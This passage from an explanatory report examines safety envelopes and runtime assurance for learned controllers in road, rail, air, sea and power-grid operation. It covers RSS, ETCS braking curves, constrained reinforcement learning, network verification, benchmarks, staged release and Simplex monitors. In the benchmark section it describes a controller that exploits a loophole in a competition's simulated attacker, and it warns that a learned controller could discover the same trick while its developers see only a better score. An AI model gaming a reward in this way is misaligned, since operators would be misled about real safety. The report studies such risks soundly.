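RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_accel. After that, it must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped until then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows these rules never hits the one in front. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop. The proof holds only while the front car brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse.

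The RSS rules set a separate limit on the controller's acceleration for each nearby car, and the controller obeys the lowest. RSS does not require a front car to speed up when someone approaches from behind, because speeding up could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead of it. The two grid controllers that jointly overloaded three lines had each assumed that the other would do nothing, whereas an RSS car allows for what others might do and leaves some road unused as a result.

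Cars driving towards each other in the same lane need enough room for both to stop. With the numbers above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², the minimum is about 136 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, analyses same-direction and opposite-direction driving separately and assumes that a car must stop completely and change gear before switching between the two.

None of this depends on how engineers built the controller. The RSS paper proposes using reinforcement learning for part of the driving policy. A learned controller can choose any speed and lane that keep the gap above the minimum.

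### Who chooses the assumptions

With the road, traffic and speed unchanged, the minimum gap fell from 43 to 24 metres because the assumed braking rose from 4 to 6 m/s². If each car is 4.5 metres long, a lane at 72 km/h carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the larger gap and about 2,500 with the smaller one, so a manufacturer has a reason to assume stronger braking. But if worn brakes leave the car with only 4 m/s² when its software is set for 6, it will keep a gap of 24 metres where it needs 43, and the safety proof will no longer apply to it.

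The minimum gap also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If the rear car allowed for braking of any strength, it would have to treat the car ahead as already stationary. The minimum gap would then be 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

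IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, helps specify the safe operating envelope for road vehicles. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in certain driving scenarios (IEEE, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*). The assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles with or without a human driver move (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). For example, a developer whose car follows another vehicle would have to assume something about how hard that vehicle can brake. IEEE approved an amendment to the standard in 2025.

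The standard lists the assumptions, and a separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes how to find suitable values for them, update those values as a scenario unfolds, and check them against the output of the safety model. IEEE cautions that following this practice does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The standard also covers only the behaviour of other road users. In the worked example, only the rear car's own braking changed, so two developers could make the same assumptions about other road users and still arrive at different distances, one at 43 metres and the other at 24.

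The main advantage of RSS is that anyone can read and dispute its assumptions. A network that learned its following distance from recordings of human drivers also relies on assumptions about braking, but nobody can look them up.

### Movement authority and braking curves

A train can't steer around an obstacle, and a fast one needs kilometres to stop, so its driver can't rely on seeing danger in time. Railways instead give each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a particular point on the track, called the end of authority. On lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), an onboard computer supervises the train's compliance. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) describes this task as supervising speed against position, so that the train respects both its speed limits and its end of authority.

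The computer works backwards from the point where the train has to stop. If the brakes slow the train at a constant rate a, the highest speed from which it can still stop within a distance d is

v = √(2·a·d)

A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² can travel at up to 269 km/h with 4 km left before it must stop, and at up to 135 km/h with 1 km left. These maximum speeds, plotted against distance, form a braking curve. In practice the braking rate changes with the train's speed, and a downhill slope reduces it.

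*Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), by the European Union's railway agency, ERA, explains how ETCS applies the curve. Several times a second, the computer calculates the distance the train would need for emergency braking, allowing for error in the measured speed and the time the brakes take to build up force. The result is the emergency brake intervention limit. If the train passes this limit, ETCS will "bypass the human in charge" and command the emergency brake.

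The driver gets several chances to brake before that. In ERA's example, a train is travelling at 300 km/h on a slight downhill slope. ETCS first signals the driver to brake when the train is 7,513 metres from the stopping point. Nine seconds and 750 metres later, the train reaches the limit for its permitted speed. If the driver still hasn't braked, the emergency brake comes on four seconds and 333 metres after that, with about 6.4 km left.

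The calculation uses a deceleration below the brakes' normal performance, which the train should achieve almost every time. This is the normal value multiplied by one factor for variation between brakings on dry rails and another for wet rails. In the 300 km/h example, the factors are roughly 0.8 and 0.893, so ETCS uses little more than 70% of the normal deceleration. The dry-rail factor corresponds to a one-in-a-billion probability that a given emergency braking is weaker than the factor allows for.

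The train operator supplies the factors for its brakes. The infrastructure manager, which runs the track, chooses how unlikely it must be that the train brakes more weakly than assumed, and how much to allow for wet rails. The infrastructure manager, rather than the train operator, therefore decides how cautious the envelope is, whereas RSS currently leaves this to whoever implements it.

The envelope also depends on how precisely a train's braking is described. ERA calculates the limits for one short passenger train at 160 km/h in two ways. With a detailed deceleration profile, the driver gets the first instruction to brake 2,107 metres before the stopping point. If the braking is instead expressed as a single percentage, which ETCS converts with a general formula, the distance is 2,464 metres. The brakes are the same in both cases, so the extra 357 metres comes from the less detailed description.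 For a freight train travelling at only 100 km/h, the distance is 2,189 metres.

With traditional lineside signals, every train starts braking at the same place, so trains with weaker brakes have to run more slowly. ETCS lets these trains keep their speed and start braking earlier, a change that resembles Australia's move from fixed to flexible export limits. ERA (2024) provides a braking-curve calculator whose inputs include the slope, stretches with poor grip and areas where a train may not use one of its brakes.

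The emergency limit depends on the train's position, speed, acceleration and brakes, and on the track ahead. It doesn't depend on who is driving, so the same limit can apply to a human driver or a learned controller. A controller that reacts at once wouldn't need the 13 seconds that ETCS allows a human, but those seconds are fixed in the specification. Removing them would shorten the 7.5 km in ERA's example by only about 14%, because most of that distance is needed for braking.

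ETCS is more cautious than RSS about the vehicle ahead. RSS subtracts the distance that the front car covers while braking from the required gap, whereas ETCS stops the train before a fixed point, regardless of the movement of the train ahead. Ignoring the front car's movement would slow road traffic to a crawl, but railways can accept this approach because their trains run minutes apart. However, ETCS doesn't detect obstacles, so a train within every ETCS limit can still hit a lorry stuck on a level crossing inside its movement authority.

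### Flight envelopes and separation

An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and loads at which it can fly without stalling or overstressing its structure. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Slower flight needs a steeper angle, so each aircraft has a minimum speed. The maximum speed protects the structure and keeps the aircraft controllable.

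These limits depend on each other. In a level turn, the wings have to carry more than the aircraft's weight. The ratio of lift to weight is the load factor n, and for a bank angle φ

n = 1 / cos φ

Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in straight flight stalls at about 143 knots in a level 45° turn and 170 knots in a level 60° turn. At 150 knots it is well above its stall speed in straight flight, but it would stall in a level 60° turn. A controller that checks speed and bank angle separately against fixed limits would miss this. The load factor also has an upper limit. Certification rules for large airliners require a structure that can carry at least 2.5 times the aircraft's weight in manoeuvres. At high altitude, the gap between the lowest and highest safe speeds narrows, so an aircraft can leave its envelope by climbing too high.

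On some airliners, flight computers enforce parts of this envelope even against the pilot's commands. Aircraft also have a design domain, which flight manuals call operating limitations. These cover, for example, whether an aircraft may fly into known icing.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by minimum distances called separation minima. Controllers who use radar typically keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally en route and 3 nautical miles apart near airports, or 1,000 feet apart vertically at most cruising altitudes. One aircraft may therefore pass directly over another if there is enough vertical distance between them. A lighter aircraft needs extra distance behind a heavy one because of wake turbulence.

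Unlike the RSS gap, the basic radar minimum does not grow with speed. An aircraft following another at the same speed can stay 5 nautical miles behind it indefinitely, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 480 knots each would meet 19 seconds after coming within that distance. Controllers therefore have to compare predicted paths minutes ahead, and a learned adviser for air traffic control would have to do the same.

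The adviser would also need to know each aircraft's flight envelope. An instruction to slow to 150 knots might restore separation on the screen, but an aircraft that needs at least 170 knots in its current configuration can't follow it. The adviser would then have to find another solution with less time left.

### Rules in words at sea

The movement rules for ships contain few numbers. The MASS Code requires autonomous ships to follow the same international collision regulations as conventional ships. Those regulations require a safe speed and early, clear action to avoid a collision, and leave the crew to judge what this means in the circumstances. The Code also requires that any avoiding action keep the ship within its safe operating limits and not create another situation with intolerable risk.

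A learned controller needs limits it can calculate, so the designer of a ship's controller has to turn a seafarer's judgement into a set of distances and speeds. These have to vary with the waters. A minimum passing distance of one nautical mile, for example, might suit open water but would be impossible in a harbour entrance. The ship's administration then has to decide whether the set is an acceptable reading of the rules. On European railways, the specification already defines most of the equivalent limits.

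### Time and safe states

When something goes wrong, the four kinds of transport differ most in how much time a controller has to act and where it can take the vehicle. The times below are examples for particular speeds and distances.

| | What the movement limits measure | How fast a breach can develop | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Gap, speeds and braking | 3.4 seconds to a collision, if the car 43 metres ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car stays at 20 m/s | Stationary, preferably off the carriageway |
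| Rail | Speed against distance to the end of authority | 13 seconds from the first indication to automatic braking at 300 km/h | Stationary, almost anywhere |
| Air | Speed, bank and load, and distance to other aircraft | 19 seconds to close 5 nautical miles head-on, and possibly less for a stall | None until the aircraft has landed |
| Sea | Speed, course and distance to ships and shallow water | 12 minutes to close six nautical miles head-on at 15 knots each | Depends on depth, weather and traffic |

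Twelve minutes is similar to the time an overloaded power line may allow, and may well be long enough for a person on shore to help, but 3.4 seconds is too short for anyone outside the car to do so.

The safe state determines how complicated the envelope has to be. For a train, one test covers most situations: whether it can stop before the end of its movement authority. Exceptions include a fire in a tunnel, where it may be better to keep moving until the train is out. A car can also stop, but in a motorway lane it then depends on the drivers behind it to keep their distance. A ship that stops its engine drifts and soon loses the ability to steer, and it can anchor only in shallow enough water.

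Until it lands, an aircraft has to stay inside its flight envelope, keep its separation from other aircraft and have enough fuel to reach a runway. If a learned controller fails on a train, a device that applies the brakes is often enough to make the train safe, but on an aircraft, whatever takes over has to be able to fly it.

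## What can be established before a learned controller is switched on?

Once someone has written down the envelope, developers can train and test a controller against it. Training can make breaches rarer, a mathematical proof can rule some out for a stated range of inputs, and simulation shows how often the rest happen in the simulated situations. These methods leave gaps, so a careful operator hands over authority to the controller in stages.

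### Training with a limit instead of a penalty

With a fixed penalty, an engineer decides how much overload a given saving is worth. Constrained training starts from a limit instead. It builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of a control loop, which consists of states, actions, a reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c at each step, such as the minutes a line spent overloaded, and a bound d on the total. The controller should then

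maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

while keeping E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value, r for the reward and γ for the discount on later steps.

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on the cost. Training maximises

J_R − λ·(J_C − d)

where J_R is the expected reward and J_C the expected cost. If the average cost in the latest runs is above the bound, the training procedure raises λ. If it is below, the procedure lowers λ, though never below zero. The multiplier does the same job as the penalty weight κ, but training finds its value, and the people responsible for the line only have to choose d. A grid operator can judge whether an average of one minute of overload a day is acceptable. Hardly anyone could judge whether κ should be 5.

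The bound applies only to an expected value. Without discounting, a bound of one minute of overload a day allows a controller to overload a line for one minute every day, but it also allows 99 days with no overload followed by 100 minutes on the hundredth, which is long enough that the line would probably disconnect. Discounting makes this worse because later overloads count for less. With γ = 0.99, an overload 300 steps into a run counts for only 5% as much as one at the start.

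In theory, setting d to zero would forbid every breach, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But training estimates the average from a limited number of runs. A breach that happens once in 100,000 runs will usually be missing from the sample, so λ won't rise in response.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) find in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that Lagrange multipliers are the most common approach in their field, although most limits on a power system have to hold at every instant. They conclude that the method can't guarantee this and that controllers trained with it may hover around the limit. One voltage-control study they describe adds up how far each connection point strays outside a band of 5% around nominal voltage. Five points that are each 1% outside the band therefore count the same as one point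 5% outside, even though the single point is much more likely to make equipment disconnect.

Researchers have tried several alternatives. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome rather than the average outcome. If the permitted probability were one in a thousand, it would reject a controller that has one terrible day in a hundred. A barrier function adds a penalty that grows without limit as the controller nears the edge of the envelope. It has been used to relieve overloaded lines and for emergency load-shedding, but Su and colleagues still class it as a soft method because the result depends on tuning. In adversarial training, a second policy tries to find the disturbances that do the most harm. Projection methods move the policy or its actions back into a set that satisfies the limits, and one study of local distribution grids reports a safety rate of 100%. That figure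 depends on an accurate description of the safe set, and Su and colleagues warn that even methods with hard guarantees can allow brief breaches when the real system differs from the model.

Recent benchmarks make such methods easier to compare. *RL2Grid* (2025) offers standard grid-control tasks, including a version with explicit constraints. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several learned controllers that share a grid, and reports that current methods struggle when each controller sees only part of the grid and has to respect hard physical limits. Real grids have many separate operators, so they are much closer to this setting than to the single-controller one, where most of the successes have come.

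### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a region of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in that region. A program then either proves the property or produces an input that violates it, called a counterexample.

Suppose a very small network decides how many megawatts a battery should discharge to relieve a line. Its input x is the line's loading, where 1 is the rating, and its output is

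y = max(0, 100x − 90) − max(0, 100x − 110)

Each "max" is one neuron, which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. The operator wants the battery to deliver at least 10 MW whenever the loading is between 1.0 and 1.2. Testing at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 gives 10, 20 and 20 MW, but doesn't cover the loadings in between.

A verifier can instead calculate with ranges. Over the whole region, the first neuron's output lies between 10 and 30, and the second's between 0 and 10. Their difference, y, therefore lies between 0 and 30, a range too wide to prove that y is always at least 10. The verifier then splits the region at 1.1, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1.1, the second neuron contributes nothing, so y lies between 10 and 20. Above 1.1, the first neuron gives 20 to 30 and the second 0 to 10, so y is again at least 10. This proves the minimum for every loading in the region. If the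 operator had required 15 MW, the verifier would have returned x = 1.0 as a counterexample.

Splitting also makes verification slow. Each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Practical tools avoid checking most of these cases, but they can't always do so.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for some onboard computers, so they trained 45 small networks of 300 neurons each to reproduce it. A network takes the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used these networks to test a verification method called Reluplex, checking properties such as that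 a network should never indicate a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved some properties and found counterexamples to others, and some checks ran out of time.

Tools have improved a lot since then and can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that a slight change to one picture doesn't alter the result. Nobody can write down the region of all images that contain a pedestrian, so the property that matters most for a car can't be stated in this form.

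Neural networks for power-flow problems are better suited to verification, because their inputs are a manageable list of loads and generator outputs with known ranges. Andreas Venzke, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues have verified networks that classify grid states as secure or insecure, and others that choose how much each power station should produce. For the second kind, they calculated the worst breach of a limit over the whole range of demand, which was up to ten times as large as the worst found by sampling. They used the linear approximation of power flow, which leaves out voltage, but the result still shows how much sampling can miss.

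Even a complete proof covers only one decision by the network, not what happens afterwards. In the battery example, it establishes that the battery will deliver 10 MW, but whether that is enough to save the line depends on the grid.

### Competitions as benchmarks

Simulation tests the whole control loop. For power grids, the most widely used tests come from a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), which uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission system operator, RTE. A competitor's software controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations and, in some editions, change generator output. The run ends early if the grid collapses. In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Kelly (2021) says the organisers wanted to represent the problems of uncertain renewable output and sudden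 line disconnections. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists test grids with 5 to 118 substations.

Learned controllers now do very well on the small grids. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained controllers on a grid with 14 substations, where a full run lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks. With no controller acting, the grid ran for 10.5% of that time on average. A standard reinforcement learning method, improved with hand-written rules, reached 91.8%. A controller that also searches through possible sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does, reached 98.4%.

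The best version had the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid survived. With a reward that combined several objectives, the same kind of controller kept the grid running barely more than half the time. Adding terms for everything an operator cares about can therefore make a controller less safe, at least on this grid.

Zetto and colleagues write that their controller effectively solves the benchmark, but 98.4% is an average length of survival. It could mean that every run ended half a day early or that one run in sixty collapsed immediately, and an operator would regard those results very differently. The figure also averages the best scores reached during training, so it probably overstates the controller's performance a little.

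The 2026 edition uses a grid with 118 substations, 186 lines and a simulated attacker that disconnects lines without warning. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) completed 189 of the 208 week-long final test scenarios. It isn't learned. It proposes actions using standard power-flow calculations, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. When the researchers added learned components to earlier versions, a network that proposed extra actions brought no measurable gain, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. These results apply only to the networks they tried, but anyone who offers a grid operator a learned controller should have to show that it beats a controller like this one.

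Part of the controller's success came from a loophole. The simulated attacker has a list of lines it can target in each of three regions, and under the competition's rules it does not attack if any line on a region's list is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one listed line disconnected in each region, without first simulating whether disconnecting it is safe. In 764 of the researchers' own test runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed runs from 679 to 706. On a real grid, this tactic would remove lines that may be needed for N−1 security, and an attacker could choose a different target.

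Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed this trick and describe it openly. A learned controller rewarded for survival could discover the same trick in training, and its developers might see only a better score.

### The AI4REALNET protocol

A competition score is too narrow a basis for deciding whether a controller belongs in a control room. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that there was no standard protocol for testing such assistants. AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027, has since written one that uses Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

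AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* (deliverable D4.1) organises the project's work into two validation campaigns. The protocol contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official progress report to September 2025. Some indicators concern the software, such as how well it recovers after a disturbance. Others concern the people who use it, including their workload and how much they trust its advice. A controller can therefore score well on keeping trains on time but badly on whether the dispatcher can follow what it is doing.

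The protocol also uses "perturbation agents", programs that imitate faults and cyberattacks. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) built some for Grid2Op that imitate natural disruptions or deliberate attacks by changing what the controller observes, without changing the simulated grid. For example, a line at 104% of its rating might appear to the controller to be at 96%. The researchers measure robustness by the controller's stability and the effect on its reward, and resilience by how it recovers. Both kinds of error are worth testing because a controller that copes with random noise could still fail when an attacker chooses the errors. Testing with an attacker who can tamper with measurements at will shows how severe the consequences could be, but doesn't measure how often they would occur.

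*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation on the project's software, also describes a tool meant to predict when a controller is about to fail. As of February 2026, the partners planned to combine the components on a machine at RTE in April.

British researchers have had people grade air traffic control software in a simulation of UK airspace, which includes a set of scenarios certified by the regulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that the simulation runs at about ten times real time for a whole control centre and 50 times for a single sector, so a sector's full day takes about half an hour. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), assessors graded two agents, Falcon and Hawk, on four competencies. In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory on all of them. By August it was satisfactory at controlling, planning and coordination,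 but still unsatisfactory on safety. The four grades are better kept separate, because an average would have shown a great improvement despite the unsatisfactory safety grade.

### Mapping the safe region

Scenarios show whether a controller can handle particular situations, but it is often more useful to know where the boundary between success and failure lies. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) maps this boundary for a system that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple conventional controller does the steering.

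Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so trying ten values of each of five conditions would have taken 100,000 runs, or almost seven months of computing. Instead, a tool called SYSAI fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next one. It concentrates on conditions where the outcome is uncertain and near the boundary between safe and unsafe. One result is a map of starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stays within 40 feet of the centreline. The map is an estimate, not a proof, so it may have missed a small unsafe region.

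The analysis also found problems without anyone having to suspect them first. The system worked well around noon but much worse after 2 pm, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The network had been trained only on images from 9 am. One network failed when dirt on the lens covered certain parts of the picture, while a second was less accurate overall but less affected by dirt.

He and Schumann turned these findings into limits, such as allowing the system to operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. They based this design domain on measured failures instead of a designer's expectations. The closing time seems half an hour too late, since performance had already begun to drop at 2 pm.

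### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller passes every one of n independent trials. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If a controller's failure rate were above 3/n, n test runs would produce at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. So 3,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than about once in 1,000 runs. Even if the best-known entries in the 2026 competition had completed all 208 scenarios, that would have ruled out only failure rates above 1.4% per week of operation.

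This approach does not work for very rare failures. The dry-rail factor in the European train control system corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of weaker braking than assumed, and demonstrating that by trial would take three billion faultless stops. Brake engineers can instead calculate this probability from how much each component varies, but there is no comparably accepted way to calculate how a neural network's errors vary.

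The trials also have to be independent. A week on a simulated grid contains 2,016 five-minute decisions, but each one affects the next, so the week is much closer to one trial than to 2,016. Tests also lose their independence when developers use the results to improve the controller. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on one set of 208 scenarios and kept the changes that worked. Their result on the final set is better evidence because they had not seen that set.

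Above all, the bound holds only for the conditions of the trials. In the Iberian blackout, some power stations disconnected at lower voltages than the rules required. If a simulator had assumed that every station followed the rules, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure would have put no bound on the risk that day.

### Release in stages

Staged release moves the controller from recorded data to real authority. It usually begins with offline replay, in which developers feed the controller past measurements and check what it would have done. The recordings include sensor faults and odd events that simulators leave out, but they also show the consequences of the human operators' actions. If the controller would have opened a line at 14:00 and the operators moved generation instead, the data from 14:05 onwards describe a different grid from the one the controller would have faced. Developers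 can therefore use replay to judge only the controller's first decision in each situation, and they need a simulator to estimate what would have happened next.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the actual control computer to a simulator that runs in real time. This catches delayed messages, reversed signs and software that behaves differently once installed. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran into the last problem even without special hardware. In their own tests, each time the grid's layout changed, the controller recalculated the factors it used to predict how flows would shift. On the competition's platform, the same code read the layout from a copy that never changed, so it kept using the factors for the initial grid.

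The next step is shadow mode, in which the controller receives live data and calculates its actions, but the system only records them and people continue to run the plant. The operators can then review every case where the controller's choice differed from theirs, though either may have been wrong. Like replay, shadow mode doesn't test how the controller handles the results of its own decisions. Quiet periods also add little evidence. Four weeks of shadow mode contain 8,064 decisions, but if the grid was congested only 12 times, a record with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 22% per congested period.

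With limited authority, the controller starts to act, but inside a smaller envelope than it is meant to have eventually. An operator might let it control a single battery, in steps of at most 5 MW, during hours when engineers are on site, with a safety filter checking each command. The operator widens these limits as the controller's record grows. It helps to write the criteria for each stage beforehand, because it is tempting to explain away an awkward result afterwards. If developers retrain the controller, the operator has to rebuild much of this record, since the earlier trials tested a different network.

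American utilities don't yet have a common standard for this evidence. In 2026 EPRI, the electricity research institute, launched SAFERai.power to create one. The trade magazine T&D World lists three planned products: a framework of failure modes, autonomy levels and guardrails; templates for suppliers and utilities to document a system's risks; and an open-source toolkit that requires more evidence for riskier uses. More than 25 organisations have joined, including NERC and PJM, which runs the largest American grid. The toolkit had not yet been developed at launch, so utilities that wanted to start a trial then had to set their own criteria.

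## How is a learned controller kept inside its envelope while it runs?

A learned controller will eventually meet a situation that its pre-release tests did not cover, however thorough they were. Engineers therefore put another component between the controller and the plant to check each command and change it if necessary, an approach called runtime assurance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that this component is usually easier to verify than the controller because it has no performance goals. Engineers also don't have to verify it again each time they retrain the controller.

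### The Simplex architecture

The classic design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s and has four parts: the learned controller, a monitor, a switch and a backup controller.

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would produce by the next check.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system inside its envelope from that state, the switch passes the command on.
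4. If not, the switch discards the command and the backup controller takes over.

The monitor checks whether the next state is in the recoverable set, which is smaller than the envelope because a system can be inside the envelope but already unable to stay there. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

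Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second. When the lorry is 42.5 metres away, the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the next check, the car would be 40.5 metres from the lorry and travelling at 20.2 m/s, so it would need 40.8 metres to stop. The switch therefore discards the command, and the backup controller stops the car 2.5 metres short of the lorry. If the learned controller had commanded a steady 20 m/s, the switch would have passed the command on, because at the next check the car would have been 40.5 metres from the lorry and needed only 40 metres to stop.

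If the monitor had waited for one more check, the car would have hit the lorry at about 1.8 m/s. If it had waited until the car reached the limit, which here means touching the lorry, the car would have hit it at full speed. Similarly, the backup controller for an overloaded power line has to start while the remedy still has time to take effect, even if the line is still inside its envelope.

A backup controller also needs a safe state to end in. A car can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace. Without such an end state, the monitor can only verify that the next few seconds are safe.

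Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, so that the monitor only has to look up the current state. This is fast, but for a system with many variables the set may be impossible to calculate, or the calculated set may be much smaller than the true one. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state each time and check whether it reaches a safe end state. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but it needs more computing power and becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. The two approaches work well together, because if engineers establish in advance that a large region is safe, the simulation only has to reach the edge of that region.

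When the monitor uses simulation and the backup controller fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last path that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a neural network can therefore propose the backup paths, as long as a trusted component checks them.

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. In the car example, a tenth of a second of braking may make the learned controller's next command acceptable again. If the switch hands back control immediately, the car may alternate between braking and accelerating several times a second, which is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out equipment. Designers usually keep the backup controller in charge until a stated condition holds, such as an extra 10 metres of margin.

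### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

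Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. It continually predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and compares this with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffered terrain, it starts the manoeuvre. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is always the same roll and 5 g pull-up, so engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots already knew it from training.

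Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They chose this order because pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot said in a study that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. Hobbs and colleagues describe the ordering as critical to the system's acceptance.

Researchers tested when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. From these results, reported in 1995, they set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less time left than this is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The system therefore has to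 begin its recovery in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. Pilots can also choose a mode for low-level flying that has smaller buffers but gives less protection.

The system stays inactive during landing, during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exceptions follow from the first two requirements, but they leave gaps in the protection. Anyone who adapts this design for a learned controller has to list similar gaps and decide what will provide protection during them.

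The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the application. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing on someone. In an aircraft, an unnecessary pull-up can ruin a mission. False alarms might also make the people responsible for a plant lose patience with the filter.

### Standards and formal proof

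Certification is one reason aviation is interested in runtime assurance. Rules for airliners allow some failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and testing alone can't show that a neural network fails so rarely. With a Simplex design, developers can concentrate the strictest verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup controller.

The standards body ASTM International published the first standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft in 2017 and replaced it in 2021 with F3269-21, which covers aircraft systems that contain complex functions. Hobbs and colleagues write that the new version also allows filters that don't use a simple switch. NASA published preliminary recommendations in 2023.

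ASTM's architecture allows several backup functions at once, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These functions can conflict. One experimental design deals with the most serious danger first, so the aircraft might climb away from a hill and into a no-fly zone. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

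Researchers at NASA have used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify the Simplex logic. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat the untrusted controller as a black box. Their general theorem says that the whole system is safe if engineers can prove the following:

- The system starts within its limits, and either passes the monitor's test or is in a state from which the backup controller can take over.
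- While the untrusted controller runs, the system stays within its limits, and if it fails the monitor's test, the backup controller can still take over.
- From any such state, the backup controller keeps the system within its limits.

They applied the theorem to three drone examples and found how often the monitor has to check in each. In one, two drones fly towards each other along a street, and one has to move sideways to avoid the other. Suppose each flies at up to 15 m/s, they must stay 50 metres apart, and the drone that moves aside can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Moving 50 metres sideways takes √(2 × 50/4) = 5 seconds, during which the drones may come 150 metres closer. The manoeuvre therefore has to begin while they are at least 200 metres apart. A monitor that checks every half second may detect the other drone up to half a second late, which adds up to 15 metres to the distance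 needed. Checking every two seconds adds up to 60 metres.

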